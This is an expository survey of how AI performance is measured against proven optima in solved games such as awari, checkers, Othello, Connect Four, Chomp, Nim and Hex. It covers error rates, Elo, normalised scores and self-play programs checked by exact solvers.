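# Using solved games and known optima to measure how close AI is to the limits of performance

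## What a known optimum is and how distance from it is measured

For a small number of tasks, mathematicians and computer scientists know the best possible result. They have completely solved some board games, found provably shortest tours through thousands of cities, and proved that certain computations need a minimum number of steps. The *optimum* of a precisely stated task is the best achievable result, and the *headroom* is the distance between current performance and the optimum, measured in a stated unit.

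Most measurements of artificial intelligence (AI) compare a system with people or with other systems, not with a known optimum. They show which player is better, but not how much either could improve. For example, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games, took first place in every official ranking and finished significantly ahead of each of the two strongest human players. That record justifies the word "superhuman", but nobody knows how well Generals.io can be played. The agent may be nearly flawless, or a later program may beat it as easily as it beats people.

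Human experts became the usual standard partly because researchers had nothing better. In *Playing for More than the Win*, Epstein (2022) explains that challenging games have too many positions for perfect play, so researchers settled for expert behaviour as the ideal. They trained programs on the moves of top players without knowing whether those moves were the best ones. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) distinguish superhuman play from perfect play. Superhuman play beats strong practical opponents or human-level play, while perfect play means choosing an optimal move from every legal position, as judged by an *oracle*, which is an exact solver or database of optimal moves.

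### Four kinds of ceiling

The most certain limit on performance is an optimum that someone has both proved and reached. In the puzzle game 2048, a player slides numbered tiles around a grid and merges equal ones, while new tiles appear at random. Kaneko and Yamashita (2025), in *Strongly Solving 2048_{4×3}*, found the best move in every reachable position of a twelve-square version, more than 1.15 trillion positions. From the most common starting positions, optimal play scores about 50,724 points on average. A lucky player can beat that figure in a single game, but no method can have a higher average in the long run, so a program that averages 45,000 can improve by at most about 5,700 points.

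Often a proof establishes only a *bound*, a score that no method can exceed, without showing that any method can reach it. The distance from a system's score to the bound is therefore the most the system could improve, and the true headroom may be smaller. *Co-Design Gym* (2026) is a benchmark in which programs design a simulated body together with the policy that controls it. Its 100% mark for each task is the theoretical maximum return or, where the return has no maximum, a cap derived from physics. *Co-Design Gym* notes that several of these marks are loose, meaning they are higher than the best achievable return, so a system at 70% may be less than 30 points from the true optimum.

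A *conjectured limit* is one that experts believe in but have not proved. For example, cryptographers believe that a program can stretch a short secret seed into a long string of bits whose next bit no fast program without the seed can predict with noticeably more than 50% accuracy. ("Fast" means that running time grows no quicker than some polynomial in the length of the seed.) *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition and notes that the existence of such generators is a conjecture. Such beliefs deserve some caution, since several assumed limits on the speed of algorithms turned out to be wrong in 2026.

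Where no proof is available, researchers sometimes extrapolate a limit from data. Language models predict text, and their prediction error falls along a regular curve as the models grow. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, fitted curves of the form L(N) = E + A·N^(−η) to models of many sizes, all tested on the same recent web text. Here L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and A and η are constants estimated by the fit. E is the floor, which the curve approaches but never reaches. Converted to bits, their working value for the floor is about 0.46 per byte of text, within a range of 0.38 to 0.48. A model with an error of 0.55 bits per byte would therefore be 0.07 to 0.17 bits above the floor, depending on where in that range the floor lies.

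The choice of curve adds uncertainty that such a range may not include. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two well-known formulas to the same experiments on programming code. Both implied that larger computing budgets call for more data per parameter, but the need grew linearly under one formula and faster than linearly under the other. The formulas differ most outside the measured range, which is where an extrapolated floor lies.

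### Values, backward reasoning and solved games

Most proved optima come from games. Zermelo proved in 1913 that in a finite two-player game with no chance and no hidden information, if neither player can force a win, then each can avoid losing. Every position therefore has a *game-theoretic value*, the result when both sides play without error. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) starts from Zermelo's result.

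The rule for computing a position's value is called *minimax*. Suppose the player to move can choose A or B. After A, the opponent can choose between a win and a loss for that player; after B, between a win and a draw. The opponent will choose the worst result for the player, so A is worth a loss and B a draw. The player therefore picks B, and the position is a draw. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines the value V(p) of an unfinished position p as the maximum, over all legal moves m, of −V(p·m), where p·m is the position after the move. The value is negated because the turn passes to the opponent, and what is good for one side is equally bad for the other.

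In large games, nobody can follow every line of play to its end. Game programs usually look some moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is, which yields strong moves but doesn't guarantee the best ones. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

*Retrograde analysis* finds exact values by working backward from finished positions, whose values the rules fix. A position is a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program repeats this step until nothing changes, and any position still without a value is a draw. Chess *tablebases*, databases with the exact value of every position up to a given number of pieces, are built this way. Kaneko and Yamashita used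 a similar method for 2048. The sum of the tiles on the board rises by two or four every turn, so they could start with the largest sums and work down, using the value of the best move when the player moves and the average value over the possible outcomes when a random tile appears. The key computation took a few days on a personal computer.

How much of a game such work settles varies, and the standard vocabulary has three main degrees:

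- *Ultra-weakly solved*: the value of the starting position is known, possibly without any strategy for achieving it. In Hex, a connection game that cannot end in a draw, a short argument shows that the first player must have a win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make an arbitrary move and then adopt that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. The argument reveals no winning moves.
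- *Weakly solved*: there is also a strategy that secures the starting value against any replies. Checkers is the best-known example.
- *Strongly solved*: the value and an optimal move are known for every position that legal play can reach.

Epstein observes that when a game is announced as "solved", it has typically been weakly solved. Use of the term "weakly solved" also varies somewhat. Kaneko and Yamashita apply it once the value of a game's initial position is known, which most writers would call ultra-weakly solved.

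A weak solution of a drawn game guarantees the draw, but it may miss a win after an opponent's blunder, because the proof didn't require the value of that position. Grading every move of an ordinary game requires exact values for the positions that arise after mistakes, and finding them takes far more computation. In an idealised game with b moves per turn and d turns, a weak solution requires examining on the order of b^(d/2) positions if the search always tries the best move first, while a full enumeration requires b^d. With ten moves per turn and twenty turns, that is 10^10 positions for the weak solution and 10^20 for the full enumeration.

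Takizawa proposes an intermediate degree, *semi-strongly solved*, which covers every position that can arise when one side always plays a fixed optimal move and the other plays anything. For Connect Four, this cut the number of positions by a factor of about 9,000. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay, 2014) goes beyond strong solutions. An ultra-strong solution also improves the chances of beating the theoretical value against a fallible opponent, for instance by choosing the drawing move that is most likely to lead to a mistake.

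### Units of distance

For games with an oracle, the simplest measure is the *error rate*, the share of moves that worsen the game-theoretic value of the position. A low error rate can still mean errors in many games. If a player is right on 98% of moves and makes errors independently of one another, the chance of playing 40 moves without error is 0.98^40, or about 45%. This player is 2 percentage points from the ceiling in correct moves but 55 points from it in flawless games. Halving the error rate raises the share of flawless games only to 67%, and reaching 95% would take an error rate of about 0.13%. Real errors tend to cluster in hard positions, so more games are flawless than this calculation suggests, but the two measures still differ.

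In experiments, programs that did well on single moves still went wrong over many moves. Kong and colleagues trained a Connect Four program that matched the oracle on 78.5% of moves, but none of its 60 test games was error-free. Garrido Merchán tested networks whose parameters a language model had written directly, without any training. On two chess endgames, the networks succeeded at the one-move tactic in 84.9% and 100% of cases, but in full play against a resisting opponent they succeeded in 0.57% and 9.13%.

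An error rate also counts all errors equally, whereas *value lost* weights them by severity. If a win is worth one point and a draw half a point, a move that turns a win into a draw loses half a point, and one that turns a win into a loss loses a whole point. Value lost depends on the scoring scale. The Connect Four solver that Kong and colleagues used gives faster wins higher scores, so a slow but certain win loses value on that scale even though it is still a win. Othello played to win and Othello played for the largest margin are, strictly, different games, and their best moves can differ.

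For problems such as finding a short tour, the usual measure is the *optimality gap*, the percentage by which a solution is worse than the optimum. A tour of 1,050 kilometres has a gap of 5% if the shortest is 1,000 kilometres. If the shortest tour is unknown but a proof shows that none is under 990 kilometres, the gap to that lower bound is 6.1%, and the true gap can't be larger.

In prediction and lossless compression, distance from the optimum is measured in *excess bits*. The optimum is the entropy of the source, the lowest average number of bits per symbol that any lossless code can achieve. Nobody knows the exact entropy of English, but the entropy of a simple source can be calculated. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time, for example, has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. A predictor that gives heads a 70% probability averages 0.64 bits per toss, an excess of 0.17 bits. This excess,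 the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

*Elo ratings*, familiar from chess, measure the distance between players. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a draw counted as half a win, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 0.64, a lead of 200 predicts 0.76, and a lead of 400 predicts 0.91. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding a thousand points to everyone's rating would change no predictions, as *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of chess ratings, points out. The scale therefore has no natural zero or maximum. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) rates chess programs written by AI agents by inverting the formula, which converts a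 match score s into a rating difference of −400·log10(1/s − 1). A score of 75% gives 191 points and a score of 99% gives 798. A score of 100% gives infinity, so a match in which one side wins every game can't determine the distance between the two.

To compare tasks with different units, researchers rescale the results. The *normalised score* is

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is usually the result of random play. Zero then means no better than random, and one means optimal. A popular variant puts a human result where the optimum stands. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which tests learning programs on physical hardware, uses this human-normalised score, and a value above 1.0 counts as superhuman when the reference is the best human. The two can give very different impressions. If random play earns 10 points, the best human 60 and perfect play 200, a program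 with 90 points scores 1.6 on the human scale and 0.42 on the other.

A normalised score depends on both ends of its scale, so both need checking before the score is used to estimate how much improvement is still possible. On one *Co-Design Gym* task, random behaviour earns −53,173 and the reference is 720, so a program that earns −1,000 still scores 97%. At the upper end, a score labelled "optimal" may not be a proven maximum. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its optimal scores from earlier work, including 10,574 for a simulated runner, which is a conventional figure. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of research tasks for AI systems, the upper end may be an oracle or the strongest recorded solution. Matching a recorded solution gives a score of one but doesn't show how much better a solution could be.

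### Average case, worst case and limited computation

In games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, the best strategy usually picks some moves at random, and there may be no single right move to check. The standard is instead a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. *Exploitability* measures a strategy's distance from equilibrium by how much it loses on average, relative to the value of the game, to the opponent best suited to beat it. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, exploitability is zero exactly when the strategy is an equilibrium strategy.

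Rock-paper-scissors shows how a player's average-case and worst-case distances from optimal play can differ. Suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who picks at random, this player breaks even over time and looks optimal, with an average-case distance of zero. Against an opponent who always throws paper, the player loses half the rounds and wins a quarter, which gives a worst-case distance of 0.25 per round. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes exact worst-case opponents because tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward a program that exploits their flaws but is itself easy to exploit.

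A player with zero exploitability may still win less against weak opponents than a riskier player would. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy breaks even against everybody, including someone who always throws rock. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of programs that adapt to their opponents, treats this as a trade-off between safety and exploitation. "Optimal" therefore has to be defined relative to a stated opponent.

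An optimum also needs a stated budget of time and memory. The game-theoretic value of a position doesn't depend on how long it takes to find the right move. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of a chess program that always chooses the right move but may take 10^50 times too long to do so. They propose a different standard, *bounded optimality*, which is met by the best program for a given machine in a given environment. Suppose a mail-sorting machine has three ways to read an address, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds. With unlimited time, the optimum is 0.7. If the next letter arrives after six seconds, the optimum is 0.5, and a machine that achieves 0.5 cannot do better on that hardware.

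The best possible prediction also depends on the observer. Someone who knows the seed and the program can predict a pseudorandom generator's output exactly. Without the seed, an observer with limited computing time faces close to one bit of uncertainty per binary digit, if cryptographers are right in conjecturing that secure generators exist. Finzi and colleagues therefore define a time-bounded entropy, which depends on the observer's computing power.

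For most tasks the resource-limited optimum is unknown. Some program must be the best possible chess player for a computer with eight megabytes of memory, but nobody knows which program it is. Distance from perfect play in a solved game is therefore distance from what unlimited computation could do, and part of that gap may be impossible to close for any program with limited time to move.

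## Checkers, Awari and Othello: champions judged after the game was solved

Awari, checkers and Othello had champions long before anyone solved the games, in 2002, 2007 and 2023 respectively. Some of those champions had a reputation for nearly perfect play, which nobody could test until then. Experts had correctly expected all three games to be draws with perfect play, but their opinions of the players were less reliable.

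### Awari

Awari is an African board game with two rows of six pits and 48 stones. A player picks up all the stones in one of their own pits and sows them one by one around the board. If the last stone brings an opponent's pit to two or three stones, the player captures them. Whoever captures more than 24 wins.

*Awari Is Solved* (Romein and Bal, 2002) gives the exact outcome of 889 billion positions, computed by retrograde analysis, with a separate database for each number of stones on the board. Earlier teams had built databases of up to 40 stones and searched forward from the opening, but their searches did not reach the databases fast enough. Romein and Bal therefore worked backward all the way to the starting position. An existing parallel method would have needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory, but their 144 processors had a total of 72 gigabytes. Their method divided the positions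 among the processors. When one processor needed a value that another held, it passed the task to that processor and continued with other work instead of waiting. The computation took 51 hours.

Romein and Bal used the finished database to grade every move in the eight games that Marvin and Softwari, two programs of world-champion level, had played at the 2000 Computer Olympiad in London. Observers had expected nearly optimal play. Each game ended once 34 or fewer stones remained, because both programs already had exact databases for those positions. The grades therefore cover only the part of each game in which the programs could make mistakes.

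Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%. Some of the errors were in their opening books, the stored openings they played without calculation, and came as early as the third move. On a scale where +4 means a 26–22 win, Marvin lost 0.27 points per move and Softwari 0.25. Romein and Bal estimated that, at that rate, either program would lose to the database by about 27 to 21.

In these percentages, a move is wrong if it gives up any part of the best achievable margin, even when the winner stays the same. The annotated games contain 60 wrong moves, of which 30 changed the result that best play from that position would have produced. If only those 30 count as errors, each program was right about 92% of the time, which is still far from perfect at roughly one error every 13 moves.

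There is no comparable figure for human players, because the reanalysis covered only programs. Romein deposited the score database in 2024, according to the university record for Romein and Bal's fuller account, *Solving the Game of Awari using Parallel Retrograde Analysis* (2003). Somebody could now use it to grade human games in the same way.

### How Schaeffer's team solved checkers

Checkers, or 8×8 draughts, has about 5 × 10^20 positions, more than 500 million times as many as awari. That was too many to store a value for each, so Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, worked forward from the start of the game and backward from the end until the two analyses met.

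They worked backward from the end of the game to build a database with the exact value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. A managing program worked forward from the start, keeping a tree of the lines that still needed proof and picking the positions that would advance the proof with the least work. Other programs then searched from each of these positions to try to reach the database. The rules of checkers helped, because captures are compulsory and pieces leave the board quickly.

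The team first showed that Black, who moves first, can always get at least a draw. They took one opening move, from square 9 to square 13, and proved that none of White's seven replies beats it. They then showed that Black cannot force a win, for which they needed only one good White reply to each of Black's seven opening moves. Because of such shortcuts, the proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings. The forward search examined on the order of 10^14 positions, about one in every five million in the game.

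A computation that ran on many machines for years could contain errors, so Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency, and others independently verified some of the computations. Schaeffer's team also compared the main lines with published human analysis. They found no mistakes in the computer's results and only unimportant ones in the human analysis, which suggests that checkers masters understood the main lines very well.

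However, this is only a weak solution, so analysts cannot use it to grade every move of an old tournament game. They have to find past champions' errors one at a time, by deep search.

### Tinsley and Chinook

The strongest human candidate for perfection in any of these games is Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who dominated checkers for four decades. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses in the last 45 years of Tinsley's life, over thousands of games, and calls this as close to perfection as a human can come. Two of the seven were against Chinook, the program that Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began in 1989. (The 2007 paper gives only three losses for 1950 to 1991, where the earlier account implies five.)

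A 1990 game against Chinook shows how good Tinsley's judgement could be. When Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move on the board, the program was searching twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as better. Tinsley immediately said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook resigned on move 36, and Schaeffer writes that it would have had to look sixty moves ahead to see the loss. Schaeffer and Lake later proved Tinsley right in *Solving the Game of Checkers* (1996). They worked back from the final position, storing each result for use in the next search, until they had shown that the tenth move loses and that another move would have drawn.

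Tinsley's record of losses still understates his errors. Most of his opponents played for a draw, according to Schaeffer, so they rarely put him under pressure, and a missed win does not count as a loss. The 1992 world championship match against Chinook, which Tinsley won by four games to two with 33 draws, contains three documented errors that changed a result:

- In game 7 Tinsley had a winning move and played another, which only drew. Schaeffer, in *Man Versus Machine*, recalls that Tinsley defended the choice after the game and conceded the next morning that he had missed a win.
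- Game 8 was a loss through an oversight, The Independent reported.
- In game 14 Tinsley lost after forgetting a piece of analysis that he had published 30 years earlier, according to the same report.

Tinsley often recognised a mistake quickly. The Spectator (1992) traced one of the two losses to his tenth move, which he regretted almost immediately and later called a "real boner".

If those games averaged 30 moves a side, three errors in 39 games come to about one error per 400 moves. The true rate could be higher, because a check of every move might find more errors. A player's loss record also depends on the opposition. Tinsley lost about five games to people in four decades, then lost two in two weeks to a program that searched deeply and played many endgames perfectly.

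Chinook made mistakes too. In game 5 of the same match, its search rated two moves as draws, and it chose the one that looked harder for Tinsley to handle. A few more minutes of calculation would have shown that this move lost and the other drew. Chinook lost three other games. Its computer overheated during game 18, and Schaeffer, in *One Jump Ahead*, attributes the loss of game 25 to an error in its stored knowledge and that of game 39 to a gamble for a win when it was behind.

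The program then improved rapidly. Schaeffer and Lake report that by 1996 it had lost one of its last 242 games against the world's strongest players and had drawn one more from a lost position. They considered checkers solved in practice, if not in theory. Nobody can say whether Chinook had overtaken Tinsley by then, because illness forced him to withdraw from their 1994 rematch after six draws. The 2007 proof established instead that a program following it cannot lose to anyone.

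The databases also exposed errors that generations of experts had shared. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a position that masters considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook refuted this in less than a second. Schaeffer and Lake checked published openings by computer and made hundreds of corrections. But computer analysis can also be wrong if it doesn't reach an exact database. The Checker Maven, a checkers magazine, describes a game between Tinsley and Walter Hellman in which analysis with a larger database overturned an earlier computer conclusion and identified a different move as the losing one.

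### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any line of opposing discs that they enclose. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. The game has an estimated 10^28 positions, far more than checkers. Programs have regularly beaten people at it since the 1990s, as Discover's *Computer Scientist Solves The Game of Othello* notes, but those wins did not show how close the programs were to perfect play.

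Takizawa (2023), in *Othello Is Solved*, proved that Othello is a draw under perfect play, using a modified version of Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs. The proof began with all 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares and at least one legal move, counting mirror images and rotations as one. Edax evaluated each for ten seconds and spent longer on those that looked close to a draw. Takizawa then selected 2,587 positions that would be enough to prove the starting position is a draw if their predicted values were all correct.

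To test the predictions, Takizawa followed the game to positions with 36 empty squares and had Edax solve them exactly by searching to the end of the game. When an exact value contradicted the estimate, the procedure added the exact value to the known results and identified which other positions needed solving. Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total.

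All 2,587 predictions were correct. This is impressive for judgements made with most of the game still to play, but the test was easier than the one Marvin and Softwari faced. The proof had to establish only whether the result was a win, loss or draw, not the exact score. Where evaluations were equal, Takizawa favoured positions that occur often in recorded games, which are the kind that programmers tune their software to judge well. Judging a position correctly also does not guarantee choosing a correct move in every position of a game.

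Edax's quick estimates seem to be less accurate in unusual positions. Some positions that looked clearly won took surprisingly long to solve, and Takizawa suspects large, systematic errors in the formula Edax uses to evaluate a position without search. Much of the computation went into positions where one side seemed to have a clear advantage, but the result would not have been a proof without them.

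In November 2023, a participant in the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023) asked whether Takizawa's changes to Edax might cause it to overlook moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the modified code and approved it. He explained that the change affects the order and speed of the search, and that Edax already switches off its risky shortcuts when it solves a position exactly. His review supports the method, but he did not repeat the 1.5 billion solutions.

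In the other, Takizawa constructed a semi-strong solution, which also handles the opponent's mistakes, for Othello on a 6×6 board. Takizawa also tried to list every reachable position on that board but ran out of storage. A strong solution of the 8×8 game, which would let anyone grade Othello champions as Romein and Bal graded awari programs, is therefore far off. For now, no one has measured the error rate of the best human players or of Edax.

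### Why some reputations were more accurate

The awari programs seemed nearly perfect partly because neither could expose the other's mistakes. Marvin made 13 errors in the last game of the match and still won, because Softwari made 12 and repeatedly gave the advantage back. Both programs also used exact databases to play the end of every game flawlessly, which may have made their earlier play look better than it was.

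Tinsley's reputation had a firmer basis. Checkers players had published and criticised opening analysis for more than a century, and he eventually played Chinook, which could punish small mistakes. His known errors suggest that about one in 400 of his moves changed the result of a game, compared with one in 13 for the awari programs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a database graded every awari move while analysts found Tinsley's errors case by case, but the gap is large enough that the difference is probably real.

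Expert opinion about a game's value, meaning its result under perfect play, was a poor guide to the quality of play. If two players of similar strength make errors at similar rates, the errors tend to cancel, so the results can point to a draw even when individual games contain many mistakes. In awari, experts correctly believed that the game was a draw while their best programs were misplaying more than one move in eight.

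## Connect Four, Nim, Chomp and Hex: self-taught programs checked against exact answers

Chinook's programmers supplied most of its knowledge of checkers. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and learned by playing against itself. It soon beat the strongest existing programs. Nobody knows how to play those three games perfectly, so researchers have trained similar programs on smaller games, where an exact solver can check the moves.

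### How an AlphaZero-style program learns

An AlphaZero-style program combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then explores possible continuations in hundreds of short runs called simulations. At each position s along the way, it follows the move a with the highest value of

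Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, N(s) and N(s,a) count how often the search has visited the position and tried the move, and c is a constant. This formula favours moves that have done well, moves with a high probability and moves that the search has rarely tried. The program then normally plays the move that the search tried most often. After a batch of games against itself, it trains the network to predict how often the search tried each move and who won. The improved network guides the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

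The search contributes much of the strength. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a small chess network was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

The cycle can also preserve errors. If the network gives the right move a tiny probability, the search may hardly try it. And if both sides play badly, the side with the better position may lose. In Kong and colleagues' Connect Four test games, players in lost positions won 14.4% of the time because their opponents failed to take advantage. In training, such a game would teach the network that a lost position is good.

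### Connect Four and Chomp

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four wins. With perfect play, the first player wins by starting in the centre. Chomp begins with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns removing a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the upper-left corner loses.

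Kong and colleagues trained programs on Connect Four and Chomp and graded their moves with exact solvers. The Connect Four solver, written by Pascal Pons, scores moves higher for winning sooner or losing later, and a move counted as correct only if it was among the highest-scoring moves. In Chomp, a correct move leaves the opponent in a lost position. No such move exists from a lost position, so the researchers graded only moves from winning positions.

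For each setting, they trained the program three times from different random starts and graded 60 games in which it played both sides. They also tested it on positions reached by random moves. The table compares ordinary self-play with a version that also learned from the solver's answers.

| Game | Training | Correct moves | Error-free games | Correct on random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
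| Connect Four | With solver answers | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play only | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver answers | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver answers | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

With self-play alone, the program made early errors in both Chomp and Connect Four. The first player has a forced win on both Chomp boards, but the program gave it away on the first move of every game. It played Chomp reliably only near the end, when few squares remained. In Connect Four, its first error came around the second move on average.

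On square Chomp boards, the same method made no errors in the sample games. The program found the easy winning strategy for these boards. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, then copies each of the opponent's moves in the row or column the opponent didn't play in. Adding one column to the board breaks this symmetry.

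Kong and colleagues print one sample Connect Four game in full, in which the program missed the solver's best moves on eight of 39 turns. Five of those errors changed the result that perfect play would have produced. That is about one such error every eight moves, compared with one every 13 for the awari programs, though a single game is weak evidence.

To add the solver's answers, the researchers penalised the network during training whenever it gave the best moves a low probability. They did not change the search or the way the program played its practice games. The large gains in Chomp show that the network could learn much better moves than it had learned from self-play. Yet the program that played 60 flawless games on the 10×11 board still made mistakes in six of 35 random positions. The researchers also tried giving the network the last three positions instead of one, but this didn't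 help, and the program scored 48.3% and 46.3% on the two Chomp boards.

The programs trained on relatively few games of self-play, 7,000 for Chomp (10 rounds of 700) and 14,000 for Connect Four (20 rounds of 700), and the researchers tested only the final version of each. This much training did not produce perfect play in either game, but the results don't show what longer training would achieve. Larger Connect Four experiments, described below, came much closer to perfect play.

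### Perfect play in Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more objects from a single pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player can work out perfect play by hand by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by leaving an even number of ones in every column after each move.

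For example, piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The left and right columns each contain two ones, but the middle column contains only one. Writing 1 for an odd column and 0 for an even one gives 010, or 2, which is called the *exclusive-or* of the piles. To make the middle column even, the player reduces the pile of 3 (011) to 1 (001). The piles are now 1, 4 and 5. Any reply changes only one pile, so it makes at least one column odd. The first player can then make every column even again, and continues in this way until the last object is gone.

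Charles Bouton proved this rule in 1901, according to *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (Čížek, Balko and Schmid, 2025), which also explains why Nim matters for other games. A game is *impartial* if both players always have the same moves available, as in Nim and Chomp but not in chess, where each side has its own pieces. The Sprague–Grundy theorem says that in an impartial game where the last player to move wins, every position is equivalent to a single Nim pile of some size. That size is the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that isn't the pile size of any position reachable in one move. A position equivalent to an empty pile is lost for the player to move, and Kong's team used this fact to grade Chomp.

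Exact solvers can use the theorem directly. Čížek and colleagues applied it to Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game in which positions often split into independent parts. Their program computed the equivalent pile for each part and combined the results with exclusive-or, instead of searching all the parts together. It solved 42 starting positions whose outcomes nobody had known.

### Why self-play has trouble with Nim

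The Nim rule depends on *parity*, whether a count is odd or even. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that AlphaZero-style programs are poorly suited to learning it. Someone who sees most of a chess board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is winning, but in Nim a single hidden pile can make the rest of the board useless as evidence. A network that has learned part of the rule may therefore predict no better than one that has learned nothing, so it gets little reward for partial progress. Self-play makes this worse, because positions are often labeled incorrectly in early games between weak players.

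To test the argument, Zhou and Riis trained programs on Nim with five, six and seven piles. The five piles held 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects, and the larger games added a pile of 11 and then one of 13. After training, the network correctly classified positions as won or lost about 90% of the time with five piles and just over 60% with six. With seven piles, its accuracy hovered around 50%, the same as guessing, and its choice of moves was nearly random too. The seven-pile game has only 645,120 positions, and the exclusive-or of the pile sizes solves any of them instantly.

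More search did not always help. With piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven objects from the largest pile. The network gave 97.4% probability to taking eight, and the search had not found the right move after more than four million simulations. In a six-pile position, the network's top choice was also a losing move, but with only 47.4% probability. There the search tried more alternatives and had settled on the winning move by 65,536 simulations. Confident errors seem harder to correct than uncertain ones, as expected from the search formula.

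Two control experiments support the parity explanation. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each five-pile position, so it didn't need to find a pattern, though it couldn't generalise either. The table reached about 80% accuracy and chose the right move about twice as often as the network. In the second, they gave each player their own piles, which removes parity from the game, and the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training.

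The second control is weaker than it looks because the best strategy in the altered game is always to remove one object, which makes it easier than ordinary Nim in many ways besides parity. The table's remaining 20% of errors also suggest that some of the difficulty came from limited training. Zhou and Riis used only 50 to 100 simulations per move during training, compared with 800 in Kong's Chomp experiments. They also used a single type of network, which processes the piles in order even though order doesn't matter in Nim. They do not claim that self-play can never master the game.

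### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call such a program a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. These terms correspond roughly to weak and strong solutions of a game, except that a solution comes with a proof.

They give an extreme example, a Nim game with one pile of two and 100 piles of one. The winning first move is to take both objects from the larger pile. That leaves 100 single objects, so every later move is forced and the first player wins. A program can become champion of this game by memorising one move. To be an expert, it must also know how to play when the pile of two remains but some of the single objects are gone, which requires knowing whether the number of single objects left is odd or even.

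On the five-pile starting position in Nim, the network gave 97.9% probability to the winning move, but it went badly wrong on the similar position with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The strongest of Kong's Chomp programs also played perfectly from the start of the game but made mistakes on random positions.

A champion can lose its advantage if an opponent steers the game into unfamiliar positions. How serious this is depends on the game. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win and so has more control over which positions arise than a player who starts from a lost or drawn position.

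### How play improves with computing power

With enough computing power, self-taught programs can do as well in matches as a perfect player, at least on small boards. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones used MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, to mark the top of the scale of playing strength.

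On each board, the best rating for a given amount of training computation followed an S-shaped curve. With very little computation, the programs played at random. The rating then climbed by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase, until it levelled off at perfect play. At that slope, a program with twice the training computation of its opponent should score about 70%.

Larger boards had curves of nearly the same shape, shifted to the right. Each step up in board size, for example from 6×6 to 7×7, raised the computation needed for perfect play about sevenfold, so results on small boards could be used to predict the curves for larger ones. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, the computation rises by a factor of 7^6, or about 118,000, while the number of ways to arrange stones and empty cells on the board rises by a factor of 3^72, or about 10^34. The programs therefore reached perfect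 results without learning anything close to every position.

Jones also found that training and search can partly replace each other. A program with ten times as much training could reach the same rating with about one fifteenth as much search per move.

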